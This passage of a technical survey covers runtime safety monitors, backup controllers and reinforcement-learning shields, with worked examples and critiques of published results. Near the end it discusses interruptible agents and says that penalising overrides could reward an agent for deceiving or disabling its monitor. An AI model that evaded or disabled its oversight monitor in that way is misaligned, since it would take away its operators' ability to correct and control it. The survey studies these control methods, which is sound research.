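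Mehmood and colleagues required a horizontal separation of 1,500 feet and compared Black-Box Simplex with the neural networks acting alone.

| Aircraft | Diameter of starting circle | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90,000 ft | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 70,000 ft | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 70,000 ft | 277 ft | over 1,500 ft |
| 15 | 90,000 ft | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

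With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe but sent them on long detours, while Black-Box Simplex kept them much closer to their direct routes. With fifteen, the aircraft settled into a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed. For the seven-aircraft case, the researchers changed the required separation to 1,000 and 500 feet by changing the number in the monitor, whereas the networks would have needed retraining.

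These results are impressive for a system of 240 variables, which is far beyond the reach of the exact methods described earlier, but they depend on near-perfect prediction. The fifteen-aircraft case met the 1,500-foot separation rule by only half a foot, a distance an F-16 at 807 feet per second covers in less than a millisecond. The monitor made almost no prediction errors because it predicted each flight with the same kind of model that then simulated it. A small error would have broken the rule without endangering anyone, since 1,500 feet is three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. A computer simulating fifteen in turn could predict only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second cycle, so a large group would need parallel computing.

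### Backup control barrier functions

Control engineers developed a closely related design for systems that move continuously. It starts from a small invariant set, because small ones are much easier to find than large ones. Stopped cars form such a set, as long as they stay stopped. Hobbs and colleagues call it a *backup set* and give circling flight paths for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft as other examples. A state counts as safe if the backup controller would bring the system from there into the backup set within a fixed time T without breaking a safety rule on the way. Simulating a few seconds is then enough to guarantee safety indefinitely, because the system can remain in the backup set once it gets there.

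Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give a tutorial on the method. Let φ(τ, x) be the state that the backup controller reaches from x after τ seconds. Let g be a function that is at least zero wherever the state is admissible, and g_b one that is at least zero inside the backup set. The barrier function is

h(x) = the smaller of g_b(φ(T, x)) and the lowest value of g(φ(τ, x)) for τ between 0 and T.

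The states with h ≥ 0 are exactly those that pass the test, and they form an invariant set under the backup controller. For a car braking towards a wall, h equals the spare distance d − v²/(2b) from the previous section.

The method builds a safety filter from h. The filter changes the advanced controller's command as little as possible, subject to a limit on how fast h may fall:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The limit tightens as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the command may not reduce h at all. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, a car at 20 m/s with brakes of 5 m/s² gets these limits:

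| Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 28 m | 2 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 |
| 10 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A Simplex monitor would not override the advanced controller until the last row. The filter starts gradually holding the car back much sooner.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with an accurate model, the filter's optimisation problem always has a solution. If the system follows the backup controller, it moves along the path already predicted, so h doesn't fall. The backup controller's command therefore always satisfies the constraint. In practice the computer checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the constraint needs a small extra margin.

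The car at 20 m/s needs four seconds to stop. If T is three seconds, the method classes it as unsafe even on an empty road a kilometre long, because the car cannot reach the backup set in time. A longer T always enlarges the safe set in the model, but the computer then has to predict further ahead.

Relying on one fixed backup controller can make the method's safe set smaller than necessary. Chen and colleagues compared the method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a grid-based calculation that approximates the largest possible safe set. In a lane-keeping problem with three variables, a gentle backup controller gave a noticeably smaller set than the grid calculation, while a more aggressive one that also slowed the car down gave almost the same set. The grid calculation took 37.3 seconds in advance, while the backup method needed no advance calculation and took about 5 milliseconds per cycle.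 For a drone with 16 variables, the grid calculation was infeasible and the backup method took about 33 milliseconds, which is fast enough for many machines but not for the fastest control loops.

The two designs trust different things. Black-Box Simplex accepts plans from an unverified source, but each plan is a fixed list of commands that can't react if the machine drifts off course. Backup control barrier functions need a backup controller that someone has proved safe, at least inside the backup set. In return, that controller keeps correcting the machine's course all the way there. (In reinforcement learning, model predictive shielding makes a similar check on a learned policy.)

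### The first plan

Both designs still need premise 1, that the system starts in a recoverable state, because the induction can preserve a safe plan but not create one. In the case studies the first plan was easy to find because the researchers chose the starting positions. The robots began at rest, so zero acceleration was safe, and each aircraft could fly clockwise circles forever. A monitor that starts mid-flight may not find a first plan, either because none exists or because the backup controller isn't good enough to find it. Withholding control from the advanced controller is then sensible, but it doesn't make the aircraft safe.

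A system that starts with a checked backup plan can still lose it later. Suppose a monitor has checked a braking plan for an empty street and a child runs out from between two parked cars. Unless the model allowed for hidden pedestrians, the check no longer applies, and the car is in the same position as a system that started without a plan. Checking plans online helps here because, as Hobbs and colleagues note, when the surroundings change the engineer has to update only the simulation, whereas a recoverable set calculated in advance would need recalculating. The monitor can look for a way around the child at its next check, if there is still time for one.

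### When the model is wrong

Black-Box Simplex depends much less than the classical design on the backup controller performing as modelled, since the backup plan is already in memory. But it relies completely on the other half of premise 2, that the machine behaves as modelled.

The earlier car should need 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. Its monitor is set for braking at 5 m/s², but the worn brakes manage only 4, so the car actually needs 50 metres. At 45 metres from the wall, the monitor simulates the braking plan, calculates that the car would stop with 5 metres to spare, and approves the plan. A crash is already certain, because even with full braking from that moment the car would hit the wall at about 6 m/s. If it brakes only at 40 metres, when the simulated plan has no margin left, it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. The software works as designed at every step, but the induction holds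 only if the brakes deliver the assumed 5 m/s².

The monitor could detect the mistake within a fraction of a second once the car brakes. The calculated spare distance should stay constant during braking, but with the worn brakes it shrinks at a fifth of the car's speed, which is 4 metres per second at first. During emergency braking this evidence comes too late to be useful, so the monitor has to get it from earlier, ordinary braking.

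The standard reply is to treat model errors like the wind and slopes in the earlier proof, and require the plan to work for every error up to a set limit. If the car's brakes may deliver anywhere from 4 to 5 m/s², the monitor assumes 4 and allows 50 metres for stopping. If it also has to allow for the wet road in the earlier example, it will interfere on a dry day even when the car has twice the distance it needs.

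Mehmood and colleagues tried this with the seven robots. They allowed each component of position and velocity to shift by up to 0.02 in every step, and calculated the set of places each robot might reach. The calculation took only about 2 milliseconds, but the sets kept growing because a fixed list of commands doesn't correct the drift. After 12 steps, a robot's position along each axis is uncertain by about 0.64 units, and the uncertainty grows at an increasing rate. Over unlimited time, such disturbances could push two coasting robots back together, so strictly speaking no plan that ends in coasting is permanently safe against them. A plan has to end in something that resists disturbance, such as a robot actively holding its position.

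For backup control barrier functions, van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the predicted path with a tube that is certain to contain the real one. If the disturbance never exceeds ξ, and L limits how quickly two nearby paths can separate under the backup controller, the radius of the tube after τ seconds is

δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^{Lτ} − 1).

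The filter then requires the whole tube to be safe and to end inside the backup set. The tube's radius grows exponentially with time, so over long horizons it can overestimate the effect of the disturbance. In the paper's example of a braking point mass, ξ is 0.08 and L is 1, so the radius is 0.20 after 1.25 seconds and would be 4.3 after four, although the disturbance could shift the position by only about 0.74 in those four seconds. Looking further ahead therefore enlarges the safe set only up to a point. Beyond that, the tube becomes too wide to fit inside the backup set and the safe set shrinks.

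The bound is much tighter if the backup controller pulls disturbed paths back together at rate k, because the tube's radius then never exceeds ξ/k, however far ahead the filter looks. Van Wijk and colleagues used this bound for a simulated spacecraft that had to keep its rate of rotation below 1 radian per second under disturbances of up to 0.1 radians per second squared. The robust filter kept the spacecraft within the limit throughout, whereas the standard filter, which ignored the disturbance, broke it several times.

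Learning about the machine as it runs can recover some of the lost room. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) estimates the disturbance online and adds a margin for estimation error. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues estimate unknown physical quantities, such as mass and drag, with a guaranteed limit on the error in each, in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026). They simulated a drone about 59% heavier than its model. The standard filter intervened too late and let the drone drop below its minimum height. The adaptive filter kept it safe, and its margins shrank as the estimates improved.

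The margins shrink only if the data contain the relevant information. An hour of cruising, for example, produces no new data about a car's brakes, so the method of Daş and colleagues remains safe but as conservative as it was at the start.

Robust filters also lose the guarantee that the optimiser will find a solution. Van Wijk et al. and Daş et al. both say that the tightened safe set may not be invariant, so at some moments no command may satisfy the constraints. Their filters then switch to the backup controller, which is assumed to keep the backup set invariant for every disturbance or parameter value in the permitted range. The filter therefore has its own Simplex-style fallback. Someone still has to choose the range and prove that the backup controller works across all of it. If the drone had carried a heavier load than the range allowed for, the theorem would not have applied.

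Malicious disturbances are harder still. Chen and colleagues say their approach does not handle them well, and in an aircraft example they assume the other aircraft keeps a fixed heading. If an opponent were trying to defeat the plan, the designer would have to allow for every manoeuvre it could make, and the safe set could become very small.

Two papers present methods aimed at making the approach less cautious by enlarging the set that the backup controller has to reach. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) calculates, before the machine runs, a larger set of states from which an additional controller provably reaches the original backup set in time, which gives the short simulation an easier target. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) enlarges the safe set while the machine is running. Both address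 the caution that comes from looking only a few seconds ahead, but a larger target set does not remove the caution that comes from uncertainty about the machine itself.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The idea of checking a plan at every step also reached AI safety. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched a programme to build AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's aims. Tests cover only a finite number of situations, so Dalrymple wanted a proof that the probability of harm stays below a chosen limit in all the conditions the system might face. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system operate only with such a proof.

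Dalrymple listed three possible ways to train a system that could earn this kind of certificate: feeding the verifier's counterexamples back into training, using probabilistic shields to check a learning agent's actions, and making a fast verifier part of the system itself. Dalrymple's example of the third was Black-Box Simplex. Before each action, the verifier would certify that a backup controller could very probably still return the system to safety afterwards. If the certification failed or took too long, the backup controller would take over, relying on the certificate from the previous step. Dalrymple noted that an inductive proof could certify the whole system.

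The induction gives a weaker guarantee if each plan will only very probably work, because the chances of failure can add up. Mehmood and colleagues require each plan to work under every allowed disturbance, so replacing one plan with another doesn't weaken their guarantee. If a system adopts ten new plans a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, adding the chances shows only that the system's chance of failing within an hour is at most 3.6%. A useful certificate would need a much stricter limit on each plan's chance of failure, or a better argument than simple addition.

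Getting the model right is harder for ARIA's purposes than for a car. The examples in the 2024 thesis include electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, where a wrong assumption may be harder to find than a worn brake. Dalrymple recognised this, and the plan was for teams of people to audit the mathematical models and for monitors to look for signs that the real environment was departing from them.

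In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann set out version 2.0 of the thesis, which changed the programme substantially. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to arrive in time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists the machine-learning area, which had contained the Black-Box Simplex proposal, as cancelled. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools that help AI agents write mathematical models and machine-checkable proofs. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the wider aim is to make society more resilient.

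Ammann keeps runtime monitoring as an additional layer of defence, but does not name Black-Box Simplex. Monitors would compare incoming observations with the mathematical model of the environment and report discrepancies that might affect safety. Ammann also keeps the Simplex structure as one possible kind of application, in which an automated system combines a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour.

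## Backup policies and shields in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't yet predict. A crash is harmless in a simulator but can destroy a real robot. A *shield* is a module that checks a learning agent's actions and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones, both during and after training. Researchers build shields in two main ways. One is to calculate beforehand which actions are safe in each state, using a written rule and a simplified model of the world. The other is to supply a *backup policy* and let the agent act freely only while that policy could still bring it to safety.

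### Shields computed from a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) expresses the safety rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The rule can be a simple limit, such as a minimum water level in a tank, or it can depend on past events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Software translates the rule into an automaton that tracks the relevant history, in this case how long the valve has been open.

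The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment with a finite number of states. The shield comes from solving a game on this model, in which the system and the environment take turns and the system loses if the rule is ever broken. The solver works backwards from the losing states to find the set of states from which the system can always avoid losing, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it can't lead out of this winning set.

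Suppose a tank has a capacity of 10 litres. The level rises by one or two litres a second while the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by one litre a second while it is closed. The tank must not overflow or drop below one litre, and the three-second rule applies to the valve. Opening the valve at 5 litres can cause an overflow, though not immediately. The level can reach only 7 litres in the first second, but the valve has to stay open for three seconds, by which time the level could reach 11. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 4 litres and keeping it closed at 1 litre. If the tank's capacity were only 6 litres, no shield would exist, because the level could fall to 1 litre with the valve closed, and opening the valve then could overfill the tank.

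The winning set is the viability kernel of the coarse model, so every state in it has at least one safe action. This design relies on that guarantee as its fallback and has no separate backup controller. The guarantee holds only if the model allows for everything the real environment can do, and it would fail if, for example, a leak drained two litres a second.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, or let it choose and correct any unsafe choice. Both methods prevent the same violations, but they affect learning differently. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), which covers problems such as cruise control and an oil pump, agents that chose from a safe list outperformed agents that the shield corrected. When the shield corrects a choice, several safe replacements may exist, and it has to pick one without information about which is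 best for the task.

### Model predictive shielding

Backup policies also have a long history in reinforcement learning. In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) combined a function that rates how safe a state is with a backup policy that leads the system out of critical states. They tested the combination on a simplified gas turbine simulation.

Model predictive shielding is a later version that checks the backup policy at every step, much as Black-Box Simplex checks its plans. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, gives this algorithm:

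1. The learned policy proposes an action for the present state x, and the shield simulates one step to find the next state x′.
2. From x′, the shield simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches a known invariant set without first leaving the safe states, x′ is recoverable, and the robot takes the learned policy's action.
4. If the simulation leaves the safe states, or N steps run out, the robot takes the backup policy's action for x instead.

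If the check takes too long, the shield can count it as failed. The safety proof uses the same induction as the proof for a Simplex design and requires the robot to start inside the invariant set.

Bastani splits the backup policy into two parts. A *recovery policy* tries to bring the robot to rest, for example by slowing a running robot until it stands still, and a *stabilising policy* keeps it there. Only the stabilising policy needs a proof in advance. Near a resting point a simple linear controller is usually enough, and Bastani calculates an invariant set for it with a Lyapunov-like function.

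The recovery policy can be a neural network. Bastani trains it from states that the learned policy actually reaches. He stops the learned policy at a random moment and rewards the recovery policy for getting from there to the invariant set. As with the backup controller in Black-Box Simplex, nobody has to verify this network, because a bad one restricts what the agent can do but does not make it unsafe.

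Bastani tested this on a simulated cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole while moving to the right. The pole could lean by at most 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees. The learned policy had trained on 200-step runs and was perfectly safe over that length even without a shield. Over 1,000 steps, its safety rate fell almost to zero, while the shielded policy stayed completely safe. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart was still safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around rest.

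The experiment shows that a policy can look safe in training but fail on a slightly different task. It is weaker evidence for the proof, which assumes exactly known, deterministic dynamics. Calculating the invariant set also requires polynomial dynamics, but a cart-pole's equations contain sines and cosines, so Bastani used a close polynomial approximation and acknowledged that the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

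A backup policy that can only stop the agent can keep it safe but prevent it from ever finishing its task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), when the shield rejects an action, a planner searches five steps ahead for a useful alternative to stopping. It considers only states from which the ordinary backup policy could still recover, and maximises expected reward among them, using the learned policy's own estimates for what happens after the fifth step. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup policy takes over, so safety doesn't depend on the planner.

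The difference was largest in a task where the agent had to pass through small openings in two thick, rotating walls. An agent that could accelerate in any direction triggered the shield about 240 times per episode with ordinary model predictive shielding and 24 times with the planner, and its average return rose from −0.9 to 13.0. Across the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the planner reduced the average number of overrides by at least three quarters. The text of the paper gives averages of 124.1 without the planner and 24.7 with it, but the results listed for the individual tasks average 90.4 and 21.3.

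Banerjee and colleagues also define *recovery regret*, the expected loss from taking the backup's action instead of the best one available. They prove an upper bound on this regret for their planner that is proportional to γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor on future rewards and n is the number of steps planned. With a typical γ of 0.99, planning five steps ahead reduces the bound by only 5%, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step in their unoptimised code, far too long for a 50-millisecond control loop.

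### How small risks add up

With random disturbances, a shield can establish only that the backup policy will probably work, and the agent relies on that probability again at every step. If each step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A loop that runs every 50 milliseconds completes 10,000 steps in 8 minutes and 20 seconds. The chance of failure is 9.5% after 1,000 steps and more than 99.99% after 100,000.

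The usual remedy is a risk budget. The total risk is at most the sum of the risks of each step, even if they aren't independent. A designer can therefore keep the total within ε by limiting the risk of each step t to an allowance ε_t, with the allowances adding up to no more than ε. For a task of T steps, each step can get ε/T. Keeping the total within 1% over 10,000 steps, for example, takes an allowance of one in a million per step.

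If the task has no fixed end, the risk allowed at each step has to shrink over time. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) suggests ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²), which sums to ε over infinitely many steps. With ε = 1%, the first step may carry a risk of 0.6%, but the 10,000th may carry only 6 in 100 billion. By then, eight minutes in, the agent may take only actions with practically no risk.

A running risk budget wastes less, but subtracting an action's entire future risk at every step would count the same risk many times. Goodall and Belardinelli subtract only the chance of a violation in the next step, then divide by the chance of avoiding one, because the agent has survived that step. If the remaining budget is 1% and the next step carries a 0.2% risk, the agent continues with a budget of (1% − 0.2%)/(1 − 0.2%), or about 0.80%.

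Showing that a step meets its allowance can be harder than setting the allowance. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate many random runs of the backup controller and fit a box around the states it reaches at each moment. The shield accepts an action if all the boxes are safe and the last lies inside the invariant set. Two things can go wrong. The real disturbance may push the robot out of a box, which has probability ε, or the simulated runs may have been unusually mild and produced a box that is too small, which has probability δ. For n state variables, the number of runs N must satisfy

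N ≥ [n ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)] / ε².

Li and Bastani used 1,500 runs on systems with four state variables. With δ = 1%, the formula then guarantees only that each box contains about 84% of outcomes, and it requires about 10 billion runs for ε = 1 in 10,000. A standard argument that treats each side of the box separately gives a tighter bound. It guarantees 96% with 1,500 runs and requires about 535,000 runs to reach 1 in 10,000, which is still too many to simulate in every control cycle.

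Li and Bastani therefore calculated the boxes once, from a single starting state, and estimated the invariant set by sampling as well. They say that these shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee, and that their theorem, which covers one step at a time, doesn't ensure safety over unlimited time. In their tests the shielded robots were always safe, while the learned policies alone were frequently unsafe. They ran 50 scenarios with three random seeds each, so the 150 runs without a failure in each environment rule out only failure rates above about 2% per run.

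### Learning the dynamics

All the shields described so far need a model of the machine from the start. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns the model while the shield is already using it. The model is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is large where there is little data.

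In this method, a state is *ε-recoverable* if, after the learned policy chooses one action and the backup policy takes over, the machine has a probability of at least 1 − ε of reaching the invariant set within N steps without leaving the safe states. To check this, the shield predicts an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The learned policy keeps control only if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe states and the last one lies inside the invariant set. This takes much less computation than simulating thousands of random runs.

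However, the ellipsoids are too small for the guarantee. For an allowance of 1 in 10,000, the formula puts their edges 3.72 standard deviations from the centre. That distance is correct for a single one-sided limit, but with four state variables, the ellipsoid contains only about 99.2% of likely states, not 99.99%. Any one limit, such as the pole's maximum lean to the right, still holds with 99.99% probability at any one moment, but the risks add up across several limits and up to N moments. The published safety bounds therefore don't quite follow from the check. They also rest on assumptions that Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge, including that the predicted states are close to normally distributed.

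Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in ten simulated environments, including cart-poles, a car in a valley, obstacle courses and a one-legged hopping robot. An allowance of 1 in 10,000 over 200 steps gives the cart-pole a stated safety bound of 98%. By the end of training, the measured safety rate was 100% in every environment. Staying safe reduced returns in some of them. When the cart had to travel at a target speed, the shielded agent had an average return of 30.7. Constrained policy optimisation, which only limits the expected number of violations, had a return of 152 and a safety rate of 98%.

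A shielded agent can get a perfect safety score even if its learned policy contributes nothing. In the hopping robot's case, the shield overrode the agent at every step, so the backup controller chose every action, and the robot earned the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this result to the backup controller and the small invariant set around it, and note that finding large enough sets for such machines is still an open problem.

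*Robust shielding* deals with unknown dynamics differently. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) consider problems with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with some fixed but unknown probability. They try every action in every state many times in a simulator and calculate a range for each probability, with 95% confidence that all the ranges contain the true values. The shield must then keep the agent safe even under the worst combination of probabilities within those ranges.

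These ranges can be very wide. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible transitions, which share the 5% chance of error equally. If an action has caused no accidents in 10 trials, its true chance of causing one could still be as high as 65%. After 20,000 trials without an accident, the upper limit falls to 0.053%. A shield that used only the observed frequency would put the chance at zero in both cases.

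The shield also divides its risk budget between the possible next states. Suppose the budget is 1%, and an action leads to a dangerous state with probability 10% and otherwise to a state with no risk of failure. If the agent can limit the risk of failure from the dangerous state to 10%, the total risk is 10% × 10% = 1%, and the shield allows the action. If the data can't rule out a 12% chance of reaching the dangerous state, the worst-case risk is 12% × 10% = 1.2%, and the shield blocks the action.

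Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared the two kinds of shield on two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a Pac-Man game, using 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built on observed frequencies often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was low or moderate. The robust shields met it, and as the number of samples increased, their rewards approached those of a shield built on the true probabilities. With too few samples, no robust shield existed for the harder Pac-Man game because no policy was safe enough in the worst case, but knowing this is much better than relying on a shield that doesn't work.

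### Learning the backup policy as well

RECREG can also learn the backup policy during training. It trains a *task policy* to earn rewards and a backup policy to avoid violations. The backup policy receives a penalty of 1 for any violation, however late it happens, so minimising its expected penalty also minimises the probability of ever breaking the rule. The shield allows an action if the probability of an eventual violation, with the backup policy taking over from the next step, is below the current step's allowance ε_t.

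The safety theorem assumes a backup policy that, from every starting state, keeps the probability of ever breaking the rule below ε. Goodall and Belardinelli call such a policy "good enough" from the start, and it doesn't have to be the best possible one. As published, though, the theorem leaves out part of the risk. Suppose ε is 1%, divided equally over 100 steps. If the backup policy makes the first move and that move carries a 0.9% risk, the assumption still holds. The task policy can then add almost 0.01% on each of the other 99 steps, for a total of nearly 1.9%. Limiting the running total of risk to ε, with the backup policy's moves included, would solve this.

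The more serious problem is circular. The agent is allowed to explore because a backup policy can rescue it, but early in training both the backup policy and the shield's estimate of whether a rescue would work are untrained. If the estimated risks all start near zero, the shield allows every action, and the agent discovers danger by having accidents. If they all start near one, the shield blocks every action and hands control to the untrained backup policy, which may be no safer.

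RECREG's guarantees depend on whether the transition probabilities are known. If they are, the software can calculate the backup policy before training, and the guarantee applies from the first step. If they aren't, the high-probability guarantee requires the agent to have tried every action in every state on the order of (H/ε′)² × |S| times, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. H is the number of steps within which a bad action shows its consequences, ε′ is a number smaller than the step's allowance, and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.001 and 100 states, this comes to 10 billion tries for each action in each state, before the logarithmic factor. This is a worst case, and practical learning needs far fewer tries. But the guarantee still requires the agent to try the dangerous actions that the shield is meant to prevent.

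An unreliable backup policy does no harm if the check on it is reliable. Bastani's recovery policy can be completely untrained, because an exact simulation shows that it would fail. The problem becomes circular only when the agent has to learn both the backup policy and how to check it from the same dangerous experience. Each method avoids this circularity by taking something as given.

| Method | Given at the start | Learned | Safety early in training |
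|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a temporal-logic rule | A coarse model that covers everything the environment can do | Task policy | Guaranteed |
| Model predictive shielding | Exact dynamics, a proven stabilising policy | Task and recovery policies | Guaranteed, with many overrides |
| Gaussian-process shielding | A proven backup policy with its invariant set | Task policy, dynamics | Depends on how well the model judges its uncertainty |
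| Robust shielding | A simulator to sample from | Task policy, ranges for the probabilities | Guaranteed with 95% confidence, if a shield exists |
| RECREG with unknown dynamics | The rule, a risk limit | Task and backup policies, risk estimates | No guarantee yet |

Gaussian-process shielding should in principle avoid this circularity. The agent starts in a region where the backup policy provably works, and the shield lets it leave only for states where the model's uncertainty is low. But Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary safety violations early in training, which occurred because the model was poorly calibrated and underestimated its uncertainty. The proof assumes good calibration, so it doesn't cover this period. The method also assumes that someone understood the machine well enough to build the backup controller. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller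 from the simulator's dynamics.

With known probabilities, RECREG nonetheless earned more reward than ProbShield, an existing shielding method, in all four environments compared, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with coloured bombs. Its measured safety was above the required level in three of them. In the fourth it was 95.1% against a required 96%, a shortfall within the statistical error. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined RECREG with DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment and practises inside those predictions. They tested this on the Atari game Seaquest, where one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. RECREG scored higher than the comparison methods and had a low rate of violations, but the safety guarantee here depends on a neural network predicting the game accurately.

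### What overrides do to the learner

Suppose a car's learned policy chooses to accelerate towards a wall, and the shield brakes instead. The car stops safely and the agent receives a decent reward. If the training software credits that reward to "accelerate", the agent learns that accelerating towards walls works well. If it credits the reward to "brake", the agent correctly learns that braking works well but learns nothing about its own bad choice, which it may keep making.

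A third option is to make the rejected action unattractive. Banerjee and colleagues store a large penalty for it and separately record the replacement's outcome. RECREG gives it a value of zero in a setting where no reward is negative, so its value can never exceed that of an allowed action. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, under standard conditions, the task policy then converges to the best policy the shield permits.

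*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) compared several of these choices by training 880 agents to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The researchers varied the learning algorithm, the type of shield, which action the software recorded and whether overrides carried a penalty, and repeated each combination with ten random seeds. They then tested the trained agents with the shield on and off.

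These are the success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with a shield that simulates its backup controller:

| Task | Penalty for overrides | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | no | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | no | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | no | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | yes | 89% | 92% |

In 2D docking, many agents came to depend on the shield. Penalizing overrides made dependence less likely but didn't prevent it. Some agents became dependent while others with the same settings but a different random seed did not. The penalty in the docking tasks was only 0.001 per override, compared with a reward of 1 for docking, and Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties for future work. The shields that caused the least dependence switched to a backup controller at the edge of a safe set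 calculated in advance. Hamilton and colleagues think this is because such a shield intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent sees more of the consequences of its own choices.

The most consistently successful agents trained without a shield and with only a penalty for breaking the safety rules. That makes sense in a simulator, where an agent can crash as often as it needs to. For training on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a shield and penalizing the agent when the shield overrides it.

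An agent's dependence on its shield matters even if nobody plans to remove the shield. An agent that has learned to rely on its shield behaves badly when the shield is missing, so the shield and the agent's own safe behavior fail together.

Newer experiments support the same conclusion, though none repeats the 2022 study. In their Gaussian-process study, Goodall and Belardinelli ran the learned policies without the shield after each update. These policies were still unsafe at the end of training, when the shielded system no longer had any violations. Banerjee and colleagues found that with a backup that only stops the agent, overrides often became more frequent during training, because the agent learned to head straight for its goal and the shield had to stop it at the same obstacles. With the planner as the backup, overrides became rarer, presumably because the agent could copy the planner's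 routes around obstacles.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives evidence for training with a shield. Its agents choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, and longer waits reduce communication. Removing the shield and its penalty cut the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a cart-pole and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a drone. The cart-pole and the drone also strayed much further from their targets. Because the experiment removed the shield and the penalty together, it can't separate their effects, and it doesn't show how agents trained with a shield would perform without one.

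Overrides can also bias what an agent learns about the situations in which they happen. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this bias when human operators sometimes interrupt a learning agent. The goal is an agent that learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. The paper proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property, and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, lacks it but needs only a small change to gain it.

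Q-learning and Sarsa differ in how they value the next state. Suppose a warehouse robot can earn 6 points by sorting boxes indoors, or go outside, where carrying in a box earns 10. Half the times it goes out, an operator sends it back in, which earns nothing. Q-learning values being outside by the best action available there, which is worth 10, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, which is worth 5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

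This works only if the software records the action the robot actually took. If it records "carry" when the operator made the robot return, Q-learning's estimate for carrying also falls to 5. Hamilton and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, although they measured dependence on a shield rather than bias from interruptions. Dependence was more common with PPO, which learns from the actions of its current policy, than with SAC, which, like Q-learning, can learn about one policy from the actions of another.

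The two lines of research also differ in how the agent should treat overrides. A penalty for overrides teaches the agent to avoid them, which is useful if it can only do so by acting safely. If it could also avoid them by deceiving or disabling the monitor, the penalty would encourage that too. Orseau and Armstrong's approach removes this incentive by making the agent indifferent to being overridden, but the agent then has no reason to learn behavior that makes overrides unnecessary.

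## Switching too late

The safety proofs assume that the monitor knows the machine's state and that a backup command takes effect by the next control cycle. On a real machine, there is a delay between the start of a danger and the backup controller changing the machine's motion, and the advanced controller's last command keeps acting during that delay. Whether the monitor's estimate is good enough (premise 3) and the switch quick enough (premise 4) therefore depends on how far the machine can move in that time.

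### Where the time goes

A plausible set of worst-case delays for a car with a 50-millisecond control cycle looks like this:

| Stage | What happens | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The danger arises just after one check and waits for the next | 50 ms |
| Sensing and estimation | Sensors take measurements and software turns them into a state | 100 ms |
| Computation | The monitor checks the proposed command | 50 ms |
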